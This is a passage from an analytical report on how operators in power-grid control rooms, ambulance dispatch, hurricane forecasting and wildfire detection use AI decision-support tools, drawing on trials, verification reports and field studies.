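2. It discards arrangements that would overload a line, and favours those that stay safe for many hours.
3. It links the remaining arrangements into plans for the whole day and scores each plan on five aims: low loading in normal operation, low loading after a failure, few switching times, few open couplers and small changes at each switch.
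4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and picks the best few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in total.
5. It recalculates those plans with the full simulator that TenneT uses in daily operations.

The five aims conflict, so the best plan depends on how much weight each one gets. In the third step, GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random and finds the best plans for each set. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the day has three periods, only one substation can split, and the software adds up the loading of the busiest line in each period:

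| Plan | Loading in each period | Total | Switching operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never split | 80%, 98%, 80% | 258 | 0 |
| Split all day | 82%, 85%, 82% | 249 | 1 |
| Split in the middle period only | 80%, 85%, 80% | 245 | 2 |

cost of a plan = total loading + weight × number of switching operations

With a weight of 2, splitting in the middle period gives the lowest total, 249. With a weight of 6, splitting all day gives the lowest total, 255. With a weight of 12, not splitting at all is best. An optimiser with one fixed weight would return only one of these plans, although the choice depends on how much the operator minds switching.

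Grouping the plans by substation then keeps the list varied. Without this grouping, the top 20 plans might all switch the same two substations at slightly different times, which would be no use to an operator who knew that one of the substations was under repair.

In the first deployment, TenneT kept a fixed shortlist of plans, and GridOptions tested these against each day's forecast. TenneT could update the list about once a month, after discussing new plans with the operators. The full search took too long to run every day, and it would have given operators a new set of unfamiliar plans to study each evening. Using a shortlist makes the advice easier to judge, but on an unusual day the best plan may be missing from the list.

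Viebahn and colleagues report calculations in which simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20% compared with no switching. They also say the plans are better than those operators often consider, but give no figures for this. Because day-ahead forecasts usually contain errors, they propose checking plans afterwards against real-time measurements, which would show how much of the calculated gain remains.

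### Evidence for and against several options

GridOptions presents the plans as rows in a table. For every hour, the operator can see the highest loading in normal operation and after the worst single failure, how many substations need switching, and how many couplers are open. Yellow and red mark hours above the warning thresholds. The operator can therefore see, for example, that a plan clears an overload at noon but needs four extra switching operations.

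Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues call this approach evaluative AI in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), meaning software that gives evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They argue that it uses the operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. Operators have to look at the evidence to choose a plan, and if they know of a problem with one, they can choose another without rejecting the software altogether.

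This is plausible, but an operator in a hurry could just pick the plan with the fewest red cells, which would amount to following a single recommendation. Comparing options also takes time, and may have done so in Kaber and Endsley's box experiment, but that matters less on the evening before. A harder problem is that all the evidence comes from the same forecast and grid model. If the forecast leaves out a large solar park, every row will be wrong in the same direction, and comparing the rows will not reveal the error.

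### From congestion to switching

The operator starts by choosing the day and the version of the grid data to load. The first table shows the default plan, which keeps every coupler closed and which operators prefer if it is safe. If some hours are red, the operator opens a detailed table to see which equipment would overload and by how much.

The operator then adds the alternative plans to the first table, picks the most promising one and examines it in the same detail. Finally, a drawing of each substation shows which switches to change. GridOptions cannot operate the switches, so the operator has to organise the work with colleagues and other companies, and may give switching instructions by telephone.

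Most of these steps only change what is on the screen, but the choice of data at the start determines what every later table contains. If an operator loads an outdated version, the tables may all agree with each other and still describe the grid incorrectly.

### The 2025 evaluation

Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions with its eight users, all senior operators. Each worked individually through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered a questionnaire about trust. Three of them later carried out broader tasks while the researchers recorded them, then rated the tool's usability and the workload of using it.

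| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The operators had little experience of AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, though positive about their potential.

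The trust score is the more informative of the two results from all eight operators. Task success measured whether they could find the right table or drawing, not whether the tool helped them choose a better plan. The trust score shows that they could use the software well without trusting it completely, which is reasonable for people who remain responsible for the grid.

The workload and usability scores are weaker evidence. Viebahn and colleagues chose two of the three operators for their especially good performance on the first tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. The third had done less well and gave similar ratings, but one person is too few to represent the operators who needed help. The tasks also lacked the pressure of a real emergency, and the researchers acknowledge that results might differ under more stress.

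The test's largest gap is that it included no poor advice, so its results can't be used to estimate how often operators would spot such advice. The operators also made too few mistakes to test how well they recover from them.

If researchers gave each of the eight operators one bad plan in a single extra session and all eight spotted it, the true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 63%. TenneT could get a better estimate by adding a few bad plans to practice sessions over several months. Operators who plan in the evening also have time to record their own plan before they open the list. TenneT could then compare both plans with the next day's measurements.

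### How the work divides as time runs out

TenneT's operators also need help at other times of day. In his master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed that they have to search through many separate screens and programs when real conditions depart from the forecast. GridOptions gives advice, but the operator cannot tell it to keep one part of a plan and improve the rest.

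Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a version that would allow this. In two sessions, they asked operators to think aloud in the control room. They found that decisions depended heavily on how much time was left and how uncertain the forecast was. As the moment of action approaches, the forecast improves but there is less time to use it. They designed a different pattern of collaboration for each stage:

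| | Day ahead | Within the day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Time pressure | Low | Medium | High |
| Aim | Groups of plans for different forecasts | A set of plans to apply in stages | One plan that restores a safe state |
| Operator's work | Identify patterns and trends in the congestion | Set priorities, develop and compare plans | Limit the search, choose a plan and carry it out |
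| Software's work | Search across possible forecasts | Search again under the operator's conditions | Search quickly within the operator's limits |

A day ahead, the software might show four forecasts with congestion in different places. The operator picks the two most relevant, asks the software for plans for each, and has it test each plan against the other forecast. If one plan works reasonably well for both, the operator can keep it ready and wait for a better forecast.

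Within the day, the operator builds a plan in stages. If most of the good plans involve splitting the same substation, for example, the operator fixes that choice and has the software search for a second action to remove the remaining congestion, then perhaps a third in case the forecast is wrong. The software keeps testing these plans against new forecasts and alerts the operator if they are no longer sufficient.

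When the tool is used in real time, a line has already failed. The operator checks the existing plans, then asks for a quick search in one region, limited to less than five minutes, for a plan that would keep the grid safe if a second element also failed. In the earlier example, the operator had eight minutes to decide, so a five-minute search would leave three for everything else. The search also depends on the operator's diagnosis, because if the best remedy is outside the chosen region, the software will not find it.

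A case in *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) shows why operators must make some decisions before a failure occurs. At 7:00, an operator learns that one area may have a failure at about 8:30 and another at about 9:00. Three remedies would still work after the later failure. The only remedy for the earlier failure has to be in place beforehand, so the operator must decide whether to use it before knowing if the failure will happen.

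The three patterns call on the operator's judgement mostly when there is time to use it, which fits the evidence from laboratories and simulators. But their design is based on two sessions, and the interface is a prototype. Koster and colleagues did not test whether operators would make better decisions with it. The constant adjustment could also add work on a busy day, when an operator might prefer the fixed list.

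### Assistants built on language models

Some laboratories want to let operators request a study in ordinary language. The main danger is that a language model can produce a convincing but false number, so designers usually leave the calculations to conventional software.

In GridMind, a system from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, a language model interprets the request and chooses a tool, while a conventional solver calculates the power flows and the cheapest way to meet demand (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025). Every number in the reply has to come from the solver's stored results. The language model still makes some judgements, including which lines are most critical.

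Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. All six succeeded every time at scheduling generation on a standard test grid with 118 connection points. When asked for the grid's five most critical lines, five models chose the same lines and reported a highest loading of 137% after a failure. GPT-5 Mini replaced one of the lines and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues suggest that it may have found a problem the others missed, which would mean that the other five models overlooked the worst overload. Otherwise, GPT-5 Mini reported a wrong figure even though it had a solver.

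Another problem appears in one of their sample runs, where the reply gives total demand as 4,242 megawatts and total generation as 3,868, although generation has to cover both demand and losses. The assistant pointed out the gap of about 374 megawatts and suggested possible causes, but it also described the solution quality as good. The system's own checks should have rejected a far smaller imbalance. Sending calculations to a solver keeps the assistant from inventing numbers, but it can still enter a wrong input or misread the result.

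*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar plan from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies. A language model suggests actions, and a digital twin (a simulation kept up to date with the real grid) tests them. The operator can add complications, such as a communications failure, and have the actions tested again. The system then removes any action that could cause serious disruption and shows the rest to the operator, who makes the final decision. Like GridOptions, it would remove some options before the operator saw them, so the operator might not notice if it wrongly removed a good one.

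The 2024 report gives results for only one task, matching equipment names between the real-time grid model and the planning model. The language model did this in about a minute, compared with several weeks by hand, and simulations based on the two models then gave very similar results. This could help with naming problems like the one the grid expert had with ACAT, but good name matching does not show that eGridGPT can recommend a safe action.

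| | GridMind | eGridGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's job | Interpret requests, choose tools, rank critical lines | Interpret requests, suggest actions |
| Job of conventional software | Calculate flows, costs and overloads | Simulate the suggested actions |
| Models | GPT-5 family, o3, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet | Llama 3 and Mistral as base models |
| Published test | Standard test grids | Matching equipment names |
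| Operators in the test | None | None |

Choi and colleagues also planned to test eGridGPT on the North American certification exams for grid operators, but reported no scores. The exams could test eGridGPT's knowledge of procedures, but not whether an operator would notice its mistakes.

Newer models have superseded all of those in the table and may make fewer errors, so the old results are a poor guide to what a language model can do in late 2026. But a laboratory would have to repeat its tests whenever it replaced the model, since even models from the same family gave different answers about the critical lines.

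Another system, confusingly called *Grid-Mind* (2026), studies how new connections would affect the grid. It passed 49 of its 56 test scenarios. A failure rate of one in eight may be acceptable for a study that engineers review over several weeks, but not for advice that an operator has to act on within five minutes.

### What grid operators run in 2026

Most of the AI that grid companies use in 2026 helps them prepare or find information. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that US utilities use it to prioritise maintenance and forecast demand. Uneven results and poor records limit wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used or why it had acted as it did. Without such a record, a company cannot tell after an error whether the data, the software or the operator was at fault.

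One of the larger systems is at the California Independent System Operator, which coordinates reliability across much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new requests a day to take power stations or transmission equipment out of service. Khuhro says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that each night a group of AI agents reviews more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flags anything unusual. Staff see the evidence in the morning and make the decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that supplies the software, and he gives no figures for how many problems the agents miss.

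That figure matters because staff may pay less attention to requests without a flag. Khuhro reports that a panel he spoke on discussed how to test for missed events, and one answer was to keep people as a second line of defence. But the students in Skitka's study often missed events that their aid failed to announce. A stronger defence would be to have staff review a random sample of requests without knowing which the software had flagged.

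MISO, which runs the grid across 15 US states and Manitoba, has developed an assistant that answers operators' questions about procedures. Parran explains in *Building Trust in LLMs* that MISO measures separately whether an answer is true and whether the documents it cites support it. The difference matters because an answer can match an outdated procedure and still be wrong. His slides list the measures but give no scores.

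Tools that recommend actions are rarer. Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their use in grid control rooms was "still in its infancy", and in 2026 Koster and colleagues still described GridOptions as one of the first such tools. Much of the other work remains in laboratories. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) shows an alarm dashboard that runs an AI model on local computers. He lists obstacles to wider use, including confidential grid data that developers cannot train on, emergencies unlike anything in the training data, and security rules that keep utilities off the cloud. In July 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that it would test AI tools with Amazon Web Services in its own operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

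Control rooms therefore use these tools mostly hours before anyone has to act. According to NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), operators most need help later, between an abnormal event and the return to normal operation. It is sensible to start with the slower uses, since staff have time to check the advice. But success at reviewing the next day's outages would not show that an operator could safely use the same kind of software after a line had failed.

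## Live trials and forecast records in emergency management

TenneT's tests measured how well operators could use GridOptions, but could not show whether it improved their decisions about real events. Emergency services have better evidence on that question. Ambulance dispatch centres have run randomised trials on real calls, and US hurricane forecasters have for decades scored their predictions against the actual storms.

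### The Copenhagen trial

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest over the telephone can tell the caller how to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that analysed the words of each emergency call second by second and flagged the call if its estimated probability of cardiac arrest passed a threshold.

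A random number generator then divided the flagged calls into two groups. A conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen in one group, while in the other the system recorded the alert but did not show it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

The software processed 169,049 calls over 16 months, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of the calls it flagged. They compared recognition only in the 654 calls that met their other conditions and that a national registry later confirmed as cardiac arrests.

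| Measure | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls in which the dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. With this many calls, the results are compatible with anything from a loss in recognition of about 1.6 percentage points to a gain of about 6.8. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, but dispatchers without the alert did so well that even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

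Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. But it also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls, compared with 0.4% for the dispatchers. Because cardiac arrests made up less than 1% of calls, only 17.8% of the software's flags were correct.

### Why a good detector made little difference

Blomberg and colleagues think the main problem was that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. They write that they should have given the dispatchers more training and that the software needs to produce fewer false alerts. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and applied what they learned to calls where the alert was hidden, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the tool gave no explanation for its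 predictions.

Dispatchers may have been slow to act on the alerts because more than four out of five were wrong, which makes it sensible to wait for the caller's next answer before sending a physician. They recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after an alert they could see and about 22 seconds after one hidden from them, so they seem to have handled the call much as they would have without the alert.

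Another possible reason is that the software also missed most of the arrests that dispatchers missed. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all cardiac arrests, but more than 90% of those the software flagged in the trial, even when they saw no alert. The trial's exclusions could explain part of this gap.

Following every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 additional full emergency responses. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest, and a 2.7% increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often those ambulances would be needed elsewhere. Treating the alert as a prompt to ask again whether the patient is breathing normally might require fewer extra responses.

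The trial's comparison also excluded false alerts, so it cannot show whether seeing them led dispatchers to send unnecessary ambulances. It excluded calls the software did not flag as well, so it cannot show whether dispatchers became less attentive when the software gave no alert, as Skitka's students did.

### A Swedish trial in which advice helped

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested advice on which waiting patient should get the next free ambulance. Two Swedish dispatch centres sometimes had more low-priority patients waiting than ambulances to send. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button. In about half of these cases, chosen at random, the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if the model's confidence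 was high and in orange if it was not. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had assessed the patients and chose which patient to send the ambulance to.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs, or if the patients tied. The vital signs were usually those the ambulance crew measured on arrival.

| Who chose the patient | Correct choices |
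|---|---|
| Random choice (simulated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatcher without advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatcher with advice | 68.3% |
| Model alone (calculated for the cases with advice) | 72.2% |

The gain of 5.8 percentage points was barely significant (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers they used to fill in missing vital signs could make the result non-significant. They stopped the trial at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, and some dispatchers may have repeated the random draw when they received no advice.

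Dispatchers chose the marked patient 80.9% of the time. Judged by patients' vital signs, their overrides made their choices less accurate overall than the model's alone. But vital signs do not capture everything that matters, so a dispatcher who gave priority to a patient in severe pain could have made a good decision and still received a lower score.

Dispatchers could have used the confidence colours to judge when to be more sceptical of the advice. It was correct in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, yet dispatchers followed it almost equally often, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time. Showing the model's confidence did not, by itself, improve their choice of when to override the advice.

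The Swedish advice may have worked better because it came when dispatchers had asked for it and had to choose somebody. Following it required no extra ambulance. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a conversation, and following it meant sending more vehicles, usually unnecessarily. Swedish dispatchers also had more room to improve, since without advice they were only about seven points better than chance. The trials differ in too many other ways to test these explanations, and there are few others to compare. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* lists five studies of dispatch decisions, only one of which was a randomised trial.

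### How forecasters score a hurricane

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast for each active storm every six hours. Each forecast predicts the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, the NHC compares these predictions with the "best track", its reconstruction of what each storm did.

*Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) uses two main measures. Track error is the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions. Intensity error is the absolute difference between its predicted and actual wind speeds, so if the NHC predicts 100 knots, the error is 15 knots whether the wind reaches 85 or 115.

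Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the NHC also calculates skill, which is the percentage improvement over a simple baseline. For track, the baseline uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current state of the atmosphere:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast's average error two days ahead was 53.4 nautical miles, compared with 190.6 for the baseline, which is a skill of 72%.

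Forecasters see the models' predictions before they write their own, so the comparison is between a person with several models and each model alone. This tests what Vaccaro and colleagues call human-AI synergy. The main US global model finishes about an hour after the NHC publishes the forecast for the same period, so forecasters use the model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. The NHC scores this adjusted version.

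### Forecasters against models in 2025 and 2026

The NHC first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. These models learn patterns from past weather, while physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The table compares average track errors for the same set of forecasts.

| Average track error in 2025, nautical miles | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 2 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
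|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official forecast | 49.2 | 168.5 | 41.1 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 41.4 | 173.1 | 38.7 | 87.3 |
| Weighted combination of models (HCCA) | 52.5 | 162.4 | 43.2 | 121.3 |
| European physics-based model | 65.2 | 174.5 | 54.0 | 136.1 |
| US physics-based model (GFS) | 78.9 | 362.3 | 54.5 | 159.1 |

The forecasters beat both physics-based models and usually beat the combination of models, but DeepMind generally beat the forecasters. In the Atlantic, its average error was 16% lower than theirs two days ahead and 18% lower three days ahead, though Cangialosi and colleagues call its advantage there slight. The five-day averages are less certain because they rest on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same storms.

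The official forecasts were a demanding standard. Over about two decades, the NHC has cut the errors in its one- to three-day Atlantic track forecasts by about 75%. In *Forecast Verification Report, 2024 Hurricane Season*, Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) report that the NHC's track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024.

Forecasters did better on intensity. Their three-day forecasts had the same average error as DeepMind's in the Atlantic, 14.6 knots, and were more accurate in the eastern Pacific at every lead time. The European Centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but showed essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). A forecaster who trusted its wind speeds because its tracks were good would have made a serious mistake.

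DeepMind's lead in track forecasting continued in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones five days ahead, while its intensity forecasts were about as good. Much of this evidence probably comes from the Pacific, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only one Atlantic hurricane that year. The NHC will probably publish its own comparison for 2026 in spring 2027, since it published its last two verification reports in March and April.

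### What forecasters added

Average error does not measure how much a forecast changes from one update to the next. If the predicted landfall moves 80 miles north, then 80 miles south, an emergency manager may order an evacuation and cancel it six hours later. The NHC's official four- and five-day track forecasts changed less between updates in 2023–25 than those of the leading models it compared. According to Local 10, the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency.

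Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September 2026, illustrates the difference. DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its early forecasts jumped around, while the official forecast moved gradually east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. But this is one storm, and software could also smooth its forecasts by averaging recent runs. Telling a real change from a temporary one is harder, because a forecaster who waits too long for confirmation leaves people less time to evacuate.

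Forecasters also did better at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The NHC scores these predictions as follows:

critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

In 2023–25, official forecasts scored higher on this index and detected more of these events than the models available in real time. However, two of those three seasons came before the NHC started using AI models. Forecasters also made serious errors, such as underestimating how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico in 2025.

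Some of the human contribution comes before the forecast, in deciding where to collect data. Atlantic track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings are in effect, and Cangialosi and colleagues believe this is because reconnaissance aircraft and other sources then supply more data. These data help both forecasters and models, so better models do not remove the need to decide where to collect them. Cangialosi also told CNN (2025) that no AI model can get a storm's track, intensity, structure and impacts exactly right, which is also true of forecasters. Emergency managers most need to know the local impacts, which neither track error nor intensity error measures.

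### Wildfire cameras and the person who confirms

Detecting a wildfire is simpler than forecasting a storm, and software already does part of it every day. ALERTCalifornia, a network run by the University of California San Diego, has about 1,300 cameras, according to Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026). Since 2023, AI has searched their images for smoke and alerted command centres, where staff check whether an image shows a wildfire, fog or a farmer burning waste. If it is a wildfire, they decide what to send.

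In one case, a camera flagged a fire near Auburn at 2:33 a.m., before anyone had called 911. Rogers reports in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* that staff confirmed the fire and sent engines, and that crews put it out within a 30-by-30-foot area. The network's director, Neal Driscoll, told Scientific American that without a camera, crews often had to travel to a reported fire just to find out whether it was real.

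Staff sometimes act before a detection is confirmed. Phillip SeLegue of Cal Fire, the state firefighting agency, told Climate Central that when a detection arrives, "we're already starting the process of sending resources to it." This saves time, and staff can presumably still recall the engines. Pano AI, a company that runs similar cameras in other states, has a person review each alert before sending it to customers, according to KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026). In the company's early days, its software once mistook a snow blower for smoke.

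KBIA and SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California* both give figures from SeLegue for 2025, but one source's figures imply about twice as many early detections as the other's.

| Year | Fires the system detected | Detected before the public reported them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 (38%) | Rogers |
| 2025 | Not given | 915 | KBIA |
| 2025 | 3,600 | Over 50%, or more than 1,800 | SecurityInfoWatch |

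Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) attributes more than 900 early detections in California in 2025 to Alert West, a different camera platform. Infobae, citing the New York Times, reports that AI has been first to identify 51% of the state's fires since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 figures, which show that the cameras were first to detect only 8% of the 7,553 wildfires in Cal Fire's area. The 51% may refer only to fires that the cameras detected at some point.

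None of these counts shows how many alerts were false, so we cannot tell from them how much checking staff have to do for each early detection. Dust storms and clouds can look like smoke, and developers had to teach the software to ignore steam from geothermal fields in Sonoma County, according to Rogers. Gulf News' *California turns to AI to help spot wildfires* describes how Cal Fire staff helped improve the software by reviewing recorded detections and marking each one right or wrong.

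The published counts also do not show how many real fires staff dismissed as false alarms. The absence of an alert is weak evidence that there is no fire, because cameras cannot see through mountains or to the bottom of a canyon, and in 2024 they detected only 22% of the fires in Cal Fire's area. The counts also do not show how much damage early detection prevented, since some small fires would have stayed small anyway. Cal Fire could estimate this by comparing similar fires inside and outside the cameras' view.

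### Detecting, forecasting and ordering action

Evidence about emergency software often mixes three tasks that need different tests: detecting that something has happened, forecasting what will happen, and deciding what people should do about it.

| Task | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Is this smoke from a wildfire? | Check whether there was a fire |
| Forecasting | Where will the hurricane be in two days? | Measure the distance from its actual position |
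| Ordering action | Should this district evacuate tonight? | Compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe |

The accuracy of DeepMind's storm track forecasts is a good reason to give them weight, but it does not show that software should decide who evacuates. A false alert can also do more harm if it goes to the public instead of a command centre, where it may waste a few minutes. Hawaii's false missile warning in 2018 frightened people across the state.

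A simple rule shows what the order requires besides a forecast. If an evacuation would prevent the harm from a direct hit, it is worth ordering when:

probability of a hit > cost of evacuating ÷ harm the evacuation would prevent

Suppose one official thinks a hit would do ten times as much harm as an evacuation, and another thinks it would do four times as much. The first would order an evacuation when the chance of a hit is above 10%, and the second when it is above 25%. At 15% they disagree, even though both have read the same forecast correctly. A more accurate forecast would help by giving fewer probabilities between 10% and 25%, but officials would still have to decide how to weigh lives against the harm done by evacuating, which is partly an ethical question.

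The rule also shows why counting unnecessary evacuations is a poor way to judge officials. If the first official ordered ten evacuations, each at a 12% chance of a hit, about nine would look unnecessary afterwards, even though every order followed the rule. The opposite mistake is to treat a district as safe because it lies outside the NHC's cone, which shows the probable path of a storm's centre. The NHC sizes the circles that form the cone to contain two-thirds of its recent track errors, so at any given lead time the centre ends up outside the circle about a third of the time. Dangerous winds can also extend far from the centre.

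Besides whether the storm arrived, agencies could still record what forecast officials had, how long before the decision deadline they ordered the evacuation, how many people left, and whether the roads cleared in time. With records from many storms, researchers could compare officials who faced similar forecasts and test whether advice from software led to earlier orders or fewer people on the road when the winds arrived.

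## Observation and interviews: context and value judgements in routine and emergency work

To run an experiment, researchers have to decide in advance which information matters and what counts as a good decision. The Swedish dispatch trial, for example, scored choices only by patients' vital signs. Researchers who watch operators at work, or interview them afterwards, can find out what else the operators considered. But these researchers can rarely tell whether a different decision would have turned out better.

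### How fire commanders choose

Before working with Kahneman, Klein studied how fire commanders make decisions at the scene. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires.

The interviewers let each officer tell the whole story, then drew up a timeline and looked for points where the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 such points, and for each one they asked which options the officer had considered. They looked first for signs that the officer had deliberately compared options, and probed for other ways of deciding only when they found none. Officers often did not feel they had made a decision, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

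One incident, a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, differed from the rest. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it, and they made many of their decisions in groups over several hours.

| How the commander chose | Pumping station (22 decisions) | All other incidents (134 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and knew what to do | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
| Compared options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
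| Devised a new option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

Commanders made about 78% of all the decisions in under a minute. From these accounts, Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model:

1. The commander takes in cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and considers the goals and likely causes.
2. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type.
3. This brings to mind a usual action, and expectations about what should happen next.
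4. If the match is good, the commander acts. If something is unusual, the commander imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems.
5. The commander then carries out the action, adapts it or rejects it. After a rejection, the next most typical action comes to mind.
6. If events do not match the expectations, the commander reassesses the situation.

One rescue shows the fourth and fifth steps. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass. The commander considered three pieces of equipment in less than a minute. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could imagine the danger of turning her over. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. He then thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind.

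The belt was made for firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slipped out of it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that a simple rope would have worked better. He had assessed one option at a time and stopped at the first that seemed workable, so he never considered the rope. An optimiser would compare every option in its database, but somebody would have had to include the rope, and there would have been little time to enter the woman's position.

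Another case shows the value of the sixth step. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on the apparent source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was very hot but strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed within a minute because the main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together.

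These interviews show how experienced commanders describe their decisions, but not how good the decisions were. Klein and colleagues did not set out to judge this, though they found errors in some cases. Some of the incidents had happened more than five years earlier, and officers may more readily remember hunches that proved correct. The researchers also did not formally test whether different people would classify the decisions the same way. They had tried riding along on fire calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers ready.

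### A power-grid restoration, step by step

Klein helped establish the study of naturalistic decision making, which examines how experienced people make decisions in realistic conditions. Greitzer and Podmore (2008) applied this approach to grid operators in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*. They analysed scripted conversations from a simulator scenario in which operators restore a grid after a blackout. Industry experts wrote the script, so it is evidence of what experts consider realistic, not a record of real work.

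After a blackout, operators restart parts of the grid separately and then join them together. In the scenario, they want to join the West and Central areas, but the voltage is too high at the West end of the connecting line and too low at the Central end. The Central operator asks a third area, East, to adjust a generator. The voltage rises near the generator but not in Central, although the control-room screens show that the breakers between East and Central are closed.

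Someone goes to the substation and finds one breaker open, which means East and Central were never connected. A faulty switch has been signalling that the breaker is closed. Restoring supply to more customers would also change the voltages, but the line crews are overstretched and need another six hours.

The solution depends on the line between West and Central, which is live but connected only at its western end. In this state, the line acts like a capacitor and raises the voltage in West. If the operators disconnect it from West and connect it to Central, the voltage falls in West, where it is too high, and rises in Central, where it is too low. They think of this only at step 82 of the script, and finish joining the areas by step 118.

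Greitzer and Podmore suggest that a picture of how such a line behaves would probably have brought the idea to mind earlier. Such support would remind operators of something they already know, without recommending an action. A similar prompt might have helped the fire commander think of the rope. But the experts scripted the delay, so it does not show how long real operators would take or how much a prompt would help.

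Greitzer and Podmore also report from their experience of simulator training that beginners tend to close a breaker to see what happens, while experienced operators want to think the plan through first. They did not measure this. Experienced grid operators may seem slower to act than the fire commanders because grid restoration can take days, while a fire grows by the second. Greitzer, Podmore and colleagues (2010), in *Naturalistic Decision Making for Power System Operators*, describe their work as the first application of recognition-primed decisions to training grid operators.

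### What crews do on ordinary flights

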